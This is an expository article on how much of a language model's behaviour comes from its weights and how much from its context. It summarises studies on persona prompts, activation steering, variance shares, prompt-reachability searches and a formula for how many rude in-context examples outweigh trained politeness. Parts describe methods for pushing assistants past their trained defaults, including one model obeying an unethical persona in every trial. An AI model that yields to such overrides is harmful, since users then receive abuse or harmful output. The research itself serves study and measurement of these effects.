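# How much of a language model's behavior is fixed by its weights and how much by its context

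## How weights and context together produce a reply

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next fragment is, draws one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models that their developers have trained further to answer as a helpful assistant would. Every reply depends on the model's weights and its context. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and stay the same during ordinary use. The context is all the text the model takes into account when it produces the next fragment, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any pasted documents.

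It is hard to say how much of an assistant's behavior comes from its weights and how much from its context, mostly because it is unclear what "how much" would mean. Suppose a developer has trained an assistant to be polite. One user asks it how vaccines work and gets a courteous explanation. Another asks the same question but tells the assistant to be rude, and gets the explanation with an insult added. The weights are the same in both cases. Perhaps the politeness was never really in the model, or perhaps it was and the second user overrode it. Some notation helps in deciding whether those two descriptions conflict.

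### Next-token prediction

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Write w for the weights, x for the context and y for the reply. The model then defines a probability for every possible reply:

p(y | x; w)

The bar means "given", and the semicolon keeps the weights apart from the context, which changes with every message. Since the model produces one token at a time, this probability is a product:

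p(y | x; w) = p(y₁ | x; w) × p(y₂ | x, y₁; w) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂; w) × …

From the second factor on, the model's own words appear to the right of the bar as part of the context. If a reply opens with a sneer, the rest has to be a plausible continuation of that sneer. The program also draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same weights and context can produce a polite reply on one run and a curt one on the next. Claims about behavior are therefore claims about probabilities. For a behavior B, such as rudeness, p(B | x; w) is the total probability of all replies that show B.

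D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, built a toy case small enough to show both ingredients at work. They generated sequences of symbols in which each new symbol depends on one of the few symbols before it. A fixed table π gives the probability that one symbol leads to another, and this table is the same for every sequence. A short list of numbers λ gives the chance that the last symbol, or the one before it, is the one that counts, and this list changes from sequence to sequence. With two earlier positions, the prediction is

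p(next = j) = λ₁ · π(last, j) + λ₂ · π(second to last, j).

A network can store π in its weights, but it has to infer λ from the sequence. The networks that D'Angelo and Flammarion trained from scratch did roughly this. Every term in the sum multiplies something stored by something inferred, so it makes no sense to say that the weights supplied, for example, 60 percent of the prediction. Even the procedure for inferring λ is in the weights. Their networks were small and trained on artificial data, so applying this result to a chat assistant is an analogy, though a reasonable one.

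### Where the weights come from, and what training leaves open

Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, they train the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of books, web pages, code and conversations. The resulting base model isn't trained specifically to be an assistant, but the right context can make it behave like one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the traditional method, in which the input is laid out as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and the model fills in the Assistant's next line. One prompt from 2021 began with fourteen sample conversations in which the Assistant behaved helpfully. The dialogue format makes helpful replies the most probable continuation without changing any weights.

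Post-training changes the weights themselves. Developers train the model on dialogues so that helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues favor the view that this refines a character the model could already portray. Some developers explicitly aim to shape character. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models using a long description of the values it wants them to have. That document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), states that it directly shapes how Claude behaves. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a chosen dataset. Post-training relies heavily on it, and companies also use it to adapt finished models to their own purposes.

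In-context learning can look like fine-tuning from the outside, but it doesn't change the weights. If ten rude exchanges come before the vaccine question, the model may well answer rudely too. The effect disappears in a new conversation without those exchanges. If the developer had instead fine-tuned the model on them, any change would be present in every conversation.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes a context and produces a reply. They depend on both the weights and the context, and the model computes them afresh for each new token. Researchers can also alter them directly. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) averaged a model's activations over responses that displayed a trait, subtracted the average over responses that did not, and added multiples of the difference to the activations while the model was generating.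 This method, called activation steering, can make a model ruder without changing its prompt or weights. In ordinary use, nobody alters the activations, so the weights and context alone determine them.

### What an assistant has in its context

A chatbot's user usually sees only part of what the model conditions on. The company running the service may put a system prompt before the conversation, giving the assistant's name, tasks and tone. The context may also include worked examples of good answers. Then come the user's and the model's earlier messages, along with any uploaded files or search results, and finally whatever the model has already written of its current reply.

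All of this reaches the model as one long sequence of tokens, with markers that show which part is which. The markers differ between models. According to the appendix to *DIAL* (2026), a study of how strongly models follow instructions, Google's Gemma-2 has no separate place for a system prompt, and Ministral-8B's format puts the system prompt inside the user's message, just before the question. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) ran dialogues of 100 turns and managed their length with a sliding window, which moves along with the conversation. In such a setup, what a user typed an hour ago may no longer be part of x.

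### Two answers that come too quickly

Once training ends, the weights fix the entire mapping from contexts to distributions over replies, even for contexts nobody will ever type. In that sense everything is in the weights, including both the courteous explanation and the insulting one. But the weights were the same for both users, so they cannot explain why one got an insult and the other did not.

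Context alone does not determine a reply, even though a few lines of instruction can change it a great deal. A second model given the same text will reply differently. *DIAL* tests a case very close to that of the polite assistant. Six small models, already post-trained as assistants, answered 20 questions, first with no instruction about style and then with a description of an impolite persona placed before the question. Three language models rated each response for impoliteness from 0 to 100, and the median rating was the response's score.

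| Model | No instruction | Told to be impolite |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 75.2 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 0.0 | 73.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.6 | 61.8 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 39.0 |

Swapping Gemma's weights for Qwen's makes no difference to impoliteness with the neutral prompt, but makes a difference of almost 40 points with the rude one. Switching between the two prompts changes impoliteness by 78.6 points on Gemma and 39.0 on Qwen. So there is no single figure for the contribution of the weights or of the context. Each depends on which contexts and models are compared, and there are several defensible ways to make the comparison. The models here have between 1.2 and 14 billion parameters, so these particular numbers should not be applied to the much larger systems most people use.

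More extreme prompts can produce larger differences between models. Reani and colleagues gave three commercial models a persona instructing them to be deliberately unethical and psychologically harmful. GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode the instruction in all 100 trials, while Gemini-2.5-Flash complied in all 100. Like GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 never complied, but in its case the block came from the infrastructure around the model. Differences between products therefore don't always come from their weights.

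### Dispositions, defaults and steerability

We can sensibly attribute dispositions to the weights, meaning tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain contexts. Philosophers have long used this idea to describe minds. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) summarizes dispositionalism as the view that to believe something is to have a suitable set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. We can apply the same idea to models without accepting it as a theory of belief. In the notation above, a disposition toward rudeness is how p(rude | x; w) varies as x ranges over some set of contexts while w stays fixed. A single reply is one draw at one value of x, so it is weak evidence about the model's behavior across the other contexts.

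The two descriptions of the polite assistant do not conflict. With the same weights, it tends to be courteous by default, when the context doesn't specify a tone, and rude when told to be. Its tendency to follow the instruction to be rude relates to its steerability, which is how faithfully a model adopts a view, role or style when told to.

Even a neutral prompt gives the model some context, because it arrives in a chat format and the provider may have added its own instructions. Researchers therefore generally use a practical definition of "neutral". Reani and colleagues treated each model's behavior with no added persona as its default. They measured steerability as the average difference between a model's scores with a persona and its default scores on the same user messages. Over the first 33 turns, a system prompt asking for sarcasm raised inappropriate communication by 3.37 points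 for DeepSeek-V3, 3.50 for GPT-4o-mini and 4.55 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, on a scale from 1 to 7. A prompt asking for a cold, impersonal manner lowered empathic language by 2.61 to 3.23 points. Later in the conversations, the models moved back toward their defaults by very different amounts, so measuring steerability early can overstate the prompt's lasting effect.

A model's default behavior may not predict how far instructions can change it. The six models in the table are about equally impolite by default but differ by a factor of two in how impolite they become on request. A difference score can also mislead when the default is already high. The same six models scored between 67.9 and 78.0 for optimism with no instruction and between 96.0 and 99.8 when told to be optimistic. Their scores had little room to rise, so the gain of only 21 to 30 points doesn't mean they are bad at optimism.

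Prompts also give only coarse control over a model's behavior. When *DIAL* added a sentence asking models to follow the persona at a given level, from low to high, the average persona score changed by at most 6.6 points between the lowest level and the highest. In some cases, the position of the instruction mattered more. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.0 for impoliteness with the persona in the user's message and 22.5 with it in the system prompt, while Phi-4-14B scored higher with the system prompt, at 51.7 against 42.0. Because the wording was the same in both positions, the difference presumably reflects how each developer trained its model to treat them.

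How firmly the defaults hold is a matter of some disagreement. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) takes a strong line: post-training pulls models toward a generic, accommodating assistant, and when a user wants something else, the assistant often wins. Zeng and colleagues likewise start from the premise that post-training largely fixes what a model will and will not do. Their own results are more mixed than that suggests. They sorted 53 traits by whether a model shows them anyway, shows them under activation steering, or resists the method. Impoliteness fell into the steerable group in both models they examined. But of the 19 general personality and style traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B and only 7 in gpt-oss-20b. Post-training apparently commits some models much more than others. (A trait that resisted the method was not necessarily absent, since they recovered one by other means.)

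Models also commonly comply only in part. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes models that accept the role of a lawyer and offer legal advice while still introducing themselves as a language model. A model whose answers stay the same across prompts may not have firm views. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) varied only the system prompt before a questionnaire about moral values. Personas reliably changed the answers of models that passed the study's attention checks, but no prompt changed the answers of models that failed them. Those models seem more likely to have handled the questionnaire badly than to have held unusually settled moral views.

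Developers want context to override some of a model's tendencies but not others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives nearly the same example as the one used here. If a user asks the assistant to roast them, it should generally go along, despite a lower-ranking policy against being abusive, but the hard safety boundary should take precedence if a user asks for help making a bomb. By that standard, being rude to someone who had not asked for it would be a failure of the politeness training, but the rude reply about vaccines is not.

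All this assumes that a model's replies form patterns worth naming. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer seems to have changed over time. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether one underlying state of belief can predict a model's different outputs in simple decision problems, and finds that it predicts the behavior of highly capable models well but is less useful for early ones. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reserves the word "character" for a stable, integrated organization of emotional dispositions, and holds that it requires bodily regulation, continuity through time and an integrated model of oneself. Experiments on assistants mostly use the word in a less demanding sense, for the traits and values an assistant shows across many contexts, which leaves open whether the assistant has an inner life.

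There are two ways to test how firmly a trait is fixed in the thinner sense. One is to keep the weights the same and see whether the trait survives a change of context, such as new instructions, examples, a long conversation or a hostile user. The other is to keep the context the same and see whether the trait survives a small change to the weights, made by fine-tuning the model on a modest amount of new data. A trait could pass either test and fail the other. The polite assistant might turn rude after a single sentence of instruction, yet stay polite by default after training on thousands more examples about tax law. Another assistant might stay polite however often users ask it to be rude, but become rude after a brief round of fine-tuning on data unrelated to politeness. Asking how much of a model's behavior is in its weights therefore means asking which of its patterns survive each kind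 of change.

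## Four ways to measure how much each contributes

Suppose two assistants answer the question about vaccines, sometimes under a neutral prompt and sometimes under a hostile one that demands insults. The table gives the percentage of polite replies, using invented numbers.

| | Neutral prompt | Hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% |
| Model B | 90% | 80% |

Researchers measure how much of the politeness comes from the weights in four ways. The first is to count how often the behavior appears by default. The second is to calculate what share of the variation goes with the model and what share with the context. The third is to measure how much evidence a context must supply to override the default. The fourth is to determine which outputs at least one prompt could produce. These measures give quite different results for A and B.

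The default rate is the simplest measure, and it is identical for the two models, but it leaves out everything in the right-hand column. The six models in *DIAL* were also hard to tell apart by their default behavior. Default rates are also a poor guide to rare behavior. A model that gives 100 polite replies in a row could still be rude almost 3 percent of the time, which matters a lot to a company handling a million conversations a day.

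### Shares of variance

Analysis of variance is the usual statistical tool for dividing up the influence of several factors. With equal numbers of neutral and hostile prompts, the four cells of the table average 67.5 percent. Model A averages 50 percent and model B 85, so each model is 17.5 points from the overall average. Neutral prompts average 90 percent and hostile ones 45, so each kind of prompt is 22.5 points from it. If these effects simply added up, A under a hostile prompt would be polite in 67.5 − 17.5 − 22.5 = 27.5 percent of replies. The actual figure is 10 percent. Each of the four cells is 17.5 points above or below its additive prediction, and statisticians call this difference the interaction.

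Squaring the three deviations gives 306 for the model (27 percent of the total), 506 for the context (45 percent) and 306 for the interaction (27 percent).

Now suppose there are three neutral prompts for every hostile one. The same calculation, weighted accordingly, assigns 11 percent to the model, 55 percent to context and 33 percent to their interaction, although neither model has changed. The choice of models matters just as much. If an exact copy of B replaces A, context's share rises to 100 percent, even though context makes very little difference to B.

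(These are shares of the variation among the four percentages. Individual replies also vary by chance. With equal numbers of prompts, chance accounts for 49 percent of the variance among single replies, and the model's share falls to 14 percent.)

The interaction is awkward to assign because there is no arithmetical reason to credit it to the weights rather than the context. A and B behave identically under the neutral prompt and differ by 70 points under the hostile one. Analysis of variance splits that gap equally between "model" and "interaction". Someone who credits the weights with the whole gap could claim 55 percent of the variance for them instead of 27. Someone else could credit the context, because the gap appears only when a user is hostile.

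The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the classic argument against treating such shares as measures of causes. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a reprint of a 1974 article about genes and environments, begins with two men building a wall. Counting each man's bricks is a fair measure of his contribution if both lay bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick would be absurd. Weights and context contribute in the second way, as they did in D'Angelo and Flammarion's small networks.

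Lewontin argues that analysis of variance avoids this problem only by changing the question. It divides up deviations from an average that depends on which genotypes and environments are in the population. The genetic share of a trait can be small because genes have little effect on it or because everyone in the population has the same relevant genes, and the percentage can't distinguish between the two.

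How much variation would disappear if the context stayed constant depends on which context is chosen, so "45 percent context" does not measure that amount. Lewontin shows why, and the two assistants illustrate it. If every prompt is neutral, the variance falls from 1,119 squared points to zero. If every prompt is hostile, it rises to 1,225, because the models differ most on hostile prompts.

Instead, he wanted the norm of reaction, a table that gives the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. He considered such a table impossible to obtain for complex human traits, since nobody can raise the same genotype in many different environments. But a researcher can copy a language model's weights exactly and run them in thousands of contexts, so there is seldom a good reason to report the shares without the table.

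Lewontin allows one exception, when the effects add up. The gap between two models would then be the same under every prompt, so any set of prompts would reveal it, although the percentage shares would still depend on their mix. But a small interaction in a narrow sample of prompts is weak evidence that the effects add up. For example, a researcher who tested A and B on fifty polite rewordings of the vaccine question would find no interaction.

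His own examples have drawn criticism. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that they blur the line between effects and measurable factors, which hides how hard it is to get from one to the other. The same difficulty applies to language models. Finding that context has a large effect on politeness doesn't show whether the insults, the explicit request, or just the length of the prompt caused it.

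The simple version of the analysis seems to have some use for language models, although Lewontin concluded that it has none in human genetics. If a company knows that a quarter of its users are hostile, it can expect 70 percent of replies from A and 87.5 percent from B to be polite, and it can sensibly choose between them using those averages. It would be a mistake to apply the shares to a different mix of users.

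### Published shares that leave the weights out

Studies that calculate variance shares for language models often compare two parts of the context. In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) had models play various fictional police officers and respond to scenarios an officer might face. Each scenario came with six responses to choose from, one for each of six personality traits. Their results come mainly from one small model, Gemma-3-4b. The scenario explained 38.9 percent of the variance in its choices, and the average effect of the officer's persona explained another 3.8 percent.

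The ten-to-one ratio compares the scenario with the persona, and both were text in the prompt. The weights never varied, so the ratio doesn't measure how much they contribute. It also doesn't show that personas hardly matter. All of these personas were police officers, and a wider range of characters would probably have produced a larger share. Some still had strong effects. An archetype that avoids work and conflict, for example, scored more than five standard deviations below the baseline on honesty and humility.

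Yost and colleagues cite the rarity of ties as evidence that the remaining 57.3 percent of the variance isn't random noise. Their finding that repeated runs gave almost identical distributions of answers is probably better evidence. Much of the remaining variance could therefore be interaction, with particular officers reacting to particular scenarios in their own ways, but the shares alone can't confirm this.

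Other variation in the context doesn't affect its meaning. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave two personality questionnaires to 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used five personas, along with five versions each of the persona's wording, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the symbols for the answer options. The versions were meant to be equivalent, so labeling the answers A to E instead of 1 to 5, for example, shouldn't change the measured personality.

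It did change the answers. On the main questionnaire, two equivalent prompts gave distributions that were on average between half a step and a full step apart on a scale of five. Schwager and colleagues then calculated an artifact share for each item:

artifact share = variation explained by equivalent rewordings ÷ (variation explained by rewordings + variation explained by the persona)

For many items this was above 50 percent, so superficial features of the prompt had more influence than the character the model was meant to play. In most models, the instruction and the answer symbols accounted for more of this influence than the wording of the persona or the item. The persona had more influence in larger models, but some items were still above 50 percent at 14 billion parameters.

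Lewontin's argument applies to this ratio too. Five personas that contrasted more sharply would have lowered it, and the formula leaves out interactions between parts of the prompt, which Schwager and colleagues say account for much of the total variation. They also took answers from the model's probabilities for the option symbols, which don't always match what it writes when answering freely, and they didn't test large commercial models. Still, the result is a good reason not to equate a large context share with sensitivity to what the context says. A small context share is also hard to interpret. Llama-3.2-1B barely reacted to some changes in the prompt, apparently because it wasn't processing that part at all.

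### How much people vary

A model can have a character of its own even if context accounts for a large share of its behavior, as it does for most people.

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) collected three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, each from a different forum, for *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*. They scored each post on 26 scales covering personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. Differences between posts by the same person accounted for 72 to 74 percent of the variance, and differences between people accounted for the other 26 to 28 percent. The split was much the same on every scale. It also held after they subtracted each forum's average score, so differences between the forums' averages alone don't explain why a person's posts varied so much.

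The within-person figure is probably too high because it includes measurement error, likely a lot of it. GPT-4o produced the scores by filling in questionnaires as though it were the person who wrote each post, working from two different summaries of the text. On individual scales the two sets of scores barely correlated, at 0.06 on average, although the overall shape of the profiles agreed much better. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, note that the figure does not remove measurement noise, but they also cite many years of personality research that finds more variation within people than between them.

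Personality psychologists don't generally conclude from this that people lack traits. One influential approach, Whole Trait Theory, treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states around a stable level. An extrovert is quiet at funerals but talkative more often than an introvert over a month. This is very close to treating a disposition as p(B | x; w) over many contexts. The model share of 27 percent in the first version of the example would not be especially low compared with the human figures. The comparison is rough, though, because two handpicked prompts are not a fair sample of an assistant's behavior and three Reddit posts are a small sample of a person's.

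Harry and Feng also treat the interaction as more than leftover variation. They separate the response to a situation that everyone shares from the response that is specific to a person. Almost anybody becomes more formal in a job interview, so formality there reveals little about the candidate, while becoming funnier reveals something individual. Model B's politeness toward a hostile user is also an individual response. Analysis of variance counts half of it as interaction, although most people would call it the best evidence of character in the table.

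### Evidence needed to override a default

A model that is polite in 99 percent of replies and one that is polite in 99.99 percent will seem the same to most users. The difference is clearer in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a behavior divided by the probability of its absence. With natural logarithms, the first model's log-odds of being polite are 4.6 and the second's are 9.2. If context works like evidence in Bayesian reasoning, it adds to or subtracts from the log-odds. The second model would then need twice as much contrary evidence before a rude reply became as likely as a polite one. Formulas for how many examples in a prompt it takes to override a tendency are based on the same idea.

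Models A and B both start at 2.2. The hostile prompt lowers A by 4.4 but B by only 0.8, so the same text has more than five times as much effect on A. If a model became less steerable in post-training, this measure would show that it needs more evidence, even if its default had not moved. But different kinds of context have no common unit. Twenty rude examples, one blunt instruction and an hour of insults might all bring a model to the same point, and we can't work out how much of one is needed from how much of another is needed.

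One response is to average over many contexts. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, did this for factual questions, such as the capital of a given country. They first define a persuasion score, which is how far a context c moves the model's distribution over answers a to a question q:

persuasion(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) · log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

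Here p(a | q) is the distribution averaged over contexts. The susceptibility score of the question is the average persuasion score of all the contexts, each weighted by its probability:

susceptibility(q) = Σ_c p(c) · persuasion(c, q) = H(A | q) − H(A | C, q)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so susceptibility is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer. It is zero if context makes no difference and reaches its maximum, H(A | q), if context fully determines the answer. If "polite" and "rude" are the two possible answers and the two prompts are equally common, A scores 0.37 out of a maximum of 0.69, and B scores 0.01.

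This score has one advantage over variance shares. It is computed for a single model, so it doesn't change when the comparison model does. It still depends on the contexts used, and A's score drops from 0.37 to 0.29 when there are three neutral prompts for each hostile one. Du and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation.

They tested the scores on six Pythia models, a family of base models released in 2023, using 122 kinds of question. For each kind, they took 50 real people, places or other entities and 50 that GPT-4 had invented, and wrote 600 statements to put before the questions. A statement might claim that the capital of Slovenia is Oz. If training fixes a model's answers more firmly for familiar things, the model should be less susceptible to such statements when asked about Slovenia than when asked about a country that doesn't exist.

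In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, familiar entities had significantly lower susceptibility for 73 of the 122 kinds of question when the questions were open-ended and for 61 when they were yes-or-no. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed no significant difference, perhaps because its weights stored too little information about the real entities. Susceptibility also tended to be lower when an entity and its answer often appeared close together in the training data, though the correlation was modest (−0.23). How firmly the weights fix an answer therefore varies by topic within one model, and traits such as politeness are probably no more uniform.

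The persuasion score registers any change in the distribution, including one that makes the model more confident in its original answer. Statements that led the model to give the stated answer had significantly higher scores for only 59 percent of open question types and 34 percent of yes-or-no question types. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a targeted score, which measures how far a context shifts the model's original distribution toward a chosen one. The targeted score is usually more useful for questions about character, because it matters whether a hostile prompt made the assistant ruder or just more careful.

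### What some prompt can reach

The last measure is whether any prompt could produce a given output, regardless of how likely that output is. The idea comes from control theory, the study of how to steer a system, such as an aircraft, with an input signal. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treat the prompt as the signal. Given some fixed text x₀, an output y is reachable if there is a prompt u that makes the model produce y when u comes before x₀. The reachable set contains all such outputs, often with a limit on the length of u. The definition requires the model to pick its most likely token each time. If it draws tokens at random, nearly every output has some tiny probability even without a prompt, so nearly everything is reachable.

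Bhargava and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia and ran automated searches for short prompts that would force a particular next token. They tested three models from the Falcon and Llama families, which are now old. Prompts of at most ten tokens could force the passage's true next token over 97 percent of the time. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely, so a low default probability doesn't guarantee that a token will stay unlikely when the context is chosen to produce it.

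However, when the target was a token from anywhere in the model's ranking, the searches on Falcon-7b succeeded only 46.43 percent of the time. Some of the failures may have occurred because the search missed a prompt that would have worked. But Bhargava and colleagues also proved that for a single attention layer, the component in which tokens exchange information, no prompt of a given length can produce certain outputs. The weights help determine which outputs are possible, and longer prompts expand that range.

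Forcing one token shows much less control over a model than changing a disposition. A model that has to begin its reply with "Stupid" can continue "questions don't exist, so let's start with how vaccines work." From the second token on, the reply again follows the model's own probabilities. The forced token may not be very probable, since it only has to be more probable than each alternative. The search also finds a prompt for one particular passage, and that prompt is often text no user would type. Changing a disposition requires one context that shifts the probability of a whole class of replies across many questions. Bhargava and colleagues leave control over the full distribution of outputs as an open problem.

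*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to what users care about. It measures a property of the whole response, such as how formal it is on a scale from 0 to 1, and lets the user give feedback over several turns. A value counts as reachable only if prompts of the kind under study produce it, within a margin of error, with probability at least p. This is a more practical requirement than the existence of some prompt that produces the value. A value is controllable if it is reachable from nearly all opening texts, which meant at least 90 percent of them in the formality experiment.

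Sampling can then limit the chance of missing part of the model's range of replies. If the scale is divided into N intervals, the chance that m independent replies all miss a given interval of probability p is (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing any interval with probability at least p is therefore at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. With ten intervals and p = 5 percent, 104 replies are enough to find every such interval with 95 percent confidence. The calculation doesn't require knowing how the model works.

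In the main test, Cheng and colleagues asked three models with three to four billion parameters to write stories at a given level of formality, and told them after each attempt whether they had been too formal or too casual. Without examples, none of the models could cover the full range of formality within five turns, and all leaned toward formal writing. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the full range, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot after feedback.

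A model might also produce every level of formality at some point and still rarely produce the one the user asked for. Reachability alone would not distinguish A from B, since both can be polite and both can be rude. In a separate test with one turn and no examples, larger Qwen models covered more of the range, but even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing levels at random. Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees hold only for the prompts, opening texts and scoring method of a given experiment, so a model that is controllable for formal stories may not be for polite medical advice.

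## How many examples in the prompt outweigh training

An assistant that is rude in 1.8 percent of its replies has log-odds of −4 for rudeness. If its prompt contains exchanges in which it was rude, the log-odds rise, and with enough such exchanges a rude reply becomes more likely than a polite one. Treating in-context learning as Bayesian updating gives the formula for how many examples this takes.

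Under Bayes' theorem, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by a ratio:

odds after = odds before × p(evidence | hypothesis true) ÷ p(evidence | hypothesis false)

Someone reading a conversation with an unknown assistant might start with odds of 1 to 10,000 that it is a deliberately rude character, since most assistants are courteous. If the rude character insults people in 60 percent of its replies and a courteous assistant does so in 2 percent, each insult multiplies the odds by 30. Three insults bring them to 27,000 to 10,000, making the rude character more likely. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds start at −9.2 and each insult adds 3.4, so three insults bring them to 1.0.

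A language model similarly has to infer what kind of document it is given from how the document starts. On the Bayesian account, training sets the starting log-odds, and each example in the prompt adds to them. Training also determines how much each example adds, because the model learns probabilities like the 60 percent and the 2 percent during training. A model's behavior might therefore change little in a given context either because its starting log-odds are further from what the context supports or because each example shifts them less.

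In small artificial problems, researchers can calculate the ideal Bayesian prediction and compare a network's prediction with it. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained networks on sequences of balls drawn from a fixed collection of urns. A network can predict the next ball by working out which training urn the sequence came from, or by estimating the urn's mixture from the balls seen so far, as one would with an unfamiliar urn. Networks trained on few urns behaved as if only those urns existed, while networks trained on many estimated the mixture afresh. With intermediate numbers of urns, networks estimated the mixture at first and shifted towards relying on the known urns as training continued. A predictor limited to the training urns gives every other urn a prior probability of zero, which no amount of evidence in the context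 can raise.

### The crossover formula

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use this equation for the log-odds of a behavior:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

- N is the number of examples in the prompt, all of which display the behavior.
- b is the trained prior, meaning the log-odds with no examples and no steering. It is negative for a behavior the model seldom shows.
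- γ (gamma) is the amount that the first example adds.
- α (alpha), between 0 and 1, controls how quickly later examples lose value.
- m is the strength of any activation steering, and a is how far one unit of steering moves the log-odds.

Steering adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains, so Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a temporary change to the prior. Ordinary use involves no steering, so m is zero and the first term disappears.

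If every example carried the same independent evidence, as the insults did above, the exponent α would be 0 and N examples would add N times as much evidence as one. But earlier studies of language models found that the surprisal of each new example (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it) falls as more examples are added. For example n, it is about A/n^α plus a constant floor, where A is also a constant. Summing the A/n^α part over N examples gives roughly A·N^(1−α)/(1−α), which is the last term of the equation with γ = A/(1−α). The derivation follows earlier work by Wurgaft and colleagues.

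The exponent is therefore a correction that makes the equation fit observed behavior. An ideal Bayesian using the simple likelihood rule that Bigelow and colleagues start from would have α = 0. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) describes a case closer to that ideal, using controlled arithmetic tasks in which the evidence grows in direct proportion to the number of examples. The errors of tiny two-layer networks on these tasks shrank quickly as examples were added, much as the calculation predicts. Real prompts are less controlled, and twenty rude replies probably repeat much of the same information.

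The crossover point N* is the number of examples at which the behavior becomes as likely as its absence. Probability one half corresponds to log-odds of zero, so with m = 0 we need γN^(1−α) = −b, which gives

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

With invented values of α = 0.4 and γ = 0.8, the first rude example adds 0.8 to the log-odds, the tenth about 0.2 and the hundredth less than 0.1. For an assistant with b = −4, N* is 5^(1/0.6), or about 15. If further training in politeness moves b to −8, N* rises to 10^(1/0.6), or about 46. The threshold more than triples because each additional example adds less than the one before. With α = 0, it would only have doubled, from 5 to 10.

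If b stays at −4 and γ is halved to 0.4 instead, N* is again 10^(1/0.6), because the formula depends only on the ratio of b to γ. Knowing only that it takes 46 examples to outweigh a model's training therefore doesn't tell us whether the model had a stronger prior or learned more slowly from its prompt. The rest of the curve distinguishes the two cases, as these percentages of rude replies show.

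| Rude examples in the prompt | b = −4, γ = 0.8 | b = −8, γ = 0.8 | b = −4, γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 31% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 20 | 70% | 4% | 17% |
| 46 | 98% | 49% | 49% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

A company whose users mostly ask ordinary questions would much prefer the model with b = −8, which is almost never rude without examples. But that model changes more abruptly as examples are added. It is still polite 96 percent of the time after 20 examples and almost never polite after 100, so a test that stopped at 20 would wrongly suggest that the model stays polite.

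The formula does not explain why one behavior starts with a lower prior than another. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applies the same formula to how models learn the structure of graphs from a prompt, and proposes that b is more negative for more complex hypotheses. For an assistant's manners, post-training presumably affects the prior more than complexity does.

### A test on five personas

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation with five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a statement is something the model would say. Each set represented a persona that a trained assistant would normally reject: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. The persona would answer yes to half of the statements and no to the rest, so a model could not match it by always answering yes. Before the test question, the prompt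 included up to 128 other questions with the persona's answers. For each number of examples, the researchers sampled 100 such prompts and averaged the probability the model assigned to the persona's answer.

Their main model was the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B. As examples accumulated, its answers followed the S-shaped curve that the equation predicts, changing slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off. Activation steering moved the whole curve, so the model needed fewer examples when steered toward the persona and more when steered away. In the invented case above, steering that added 2 to the log-odds would lower the threshold from about 15 examples to about 5.

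To check the predictions, the researchers fitted a, b, γ and α to the results at some steering strengths and predicted the results at others. Averaged over the five personas, the correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the crossover points. Results were similar for two other assistants, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 on both measures for Gemma-2-9B.

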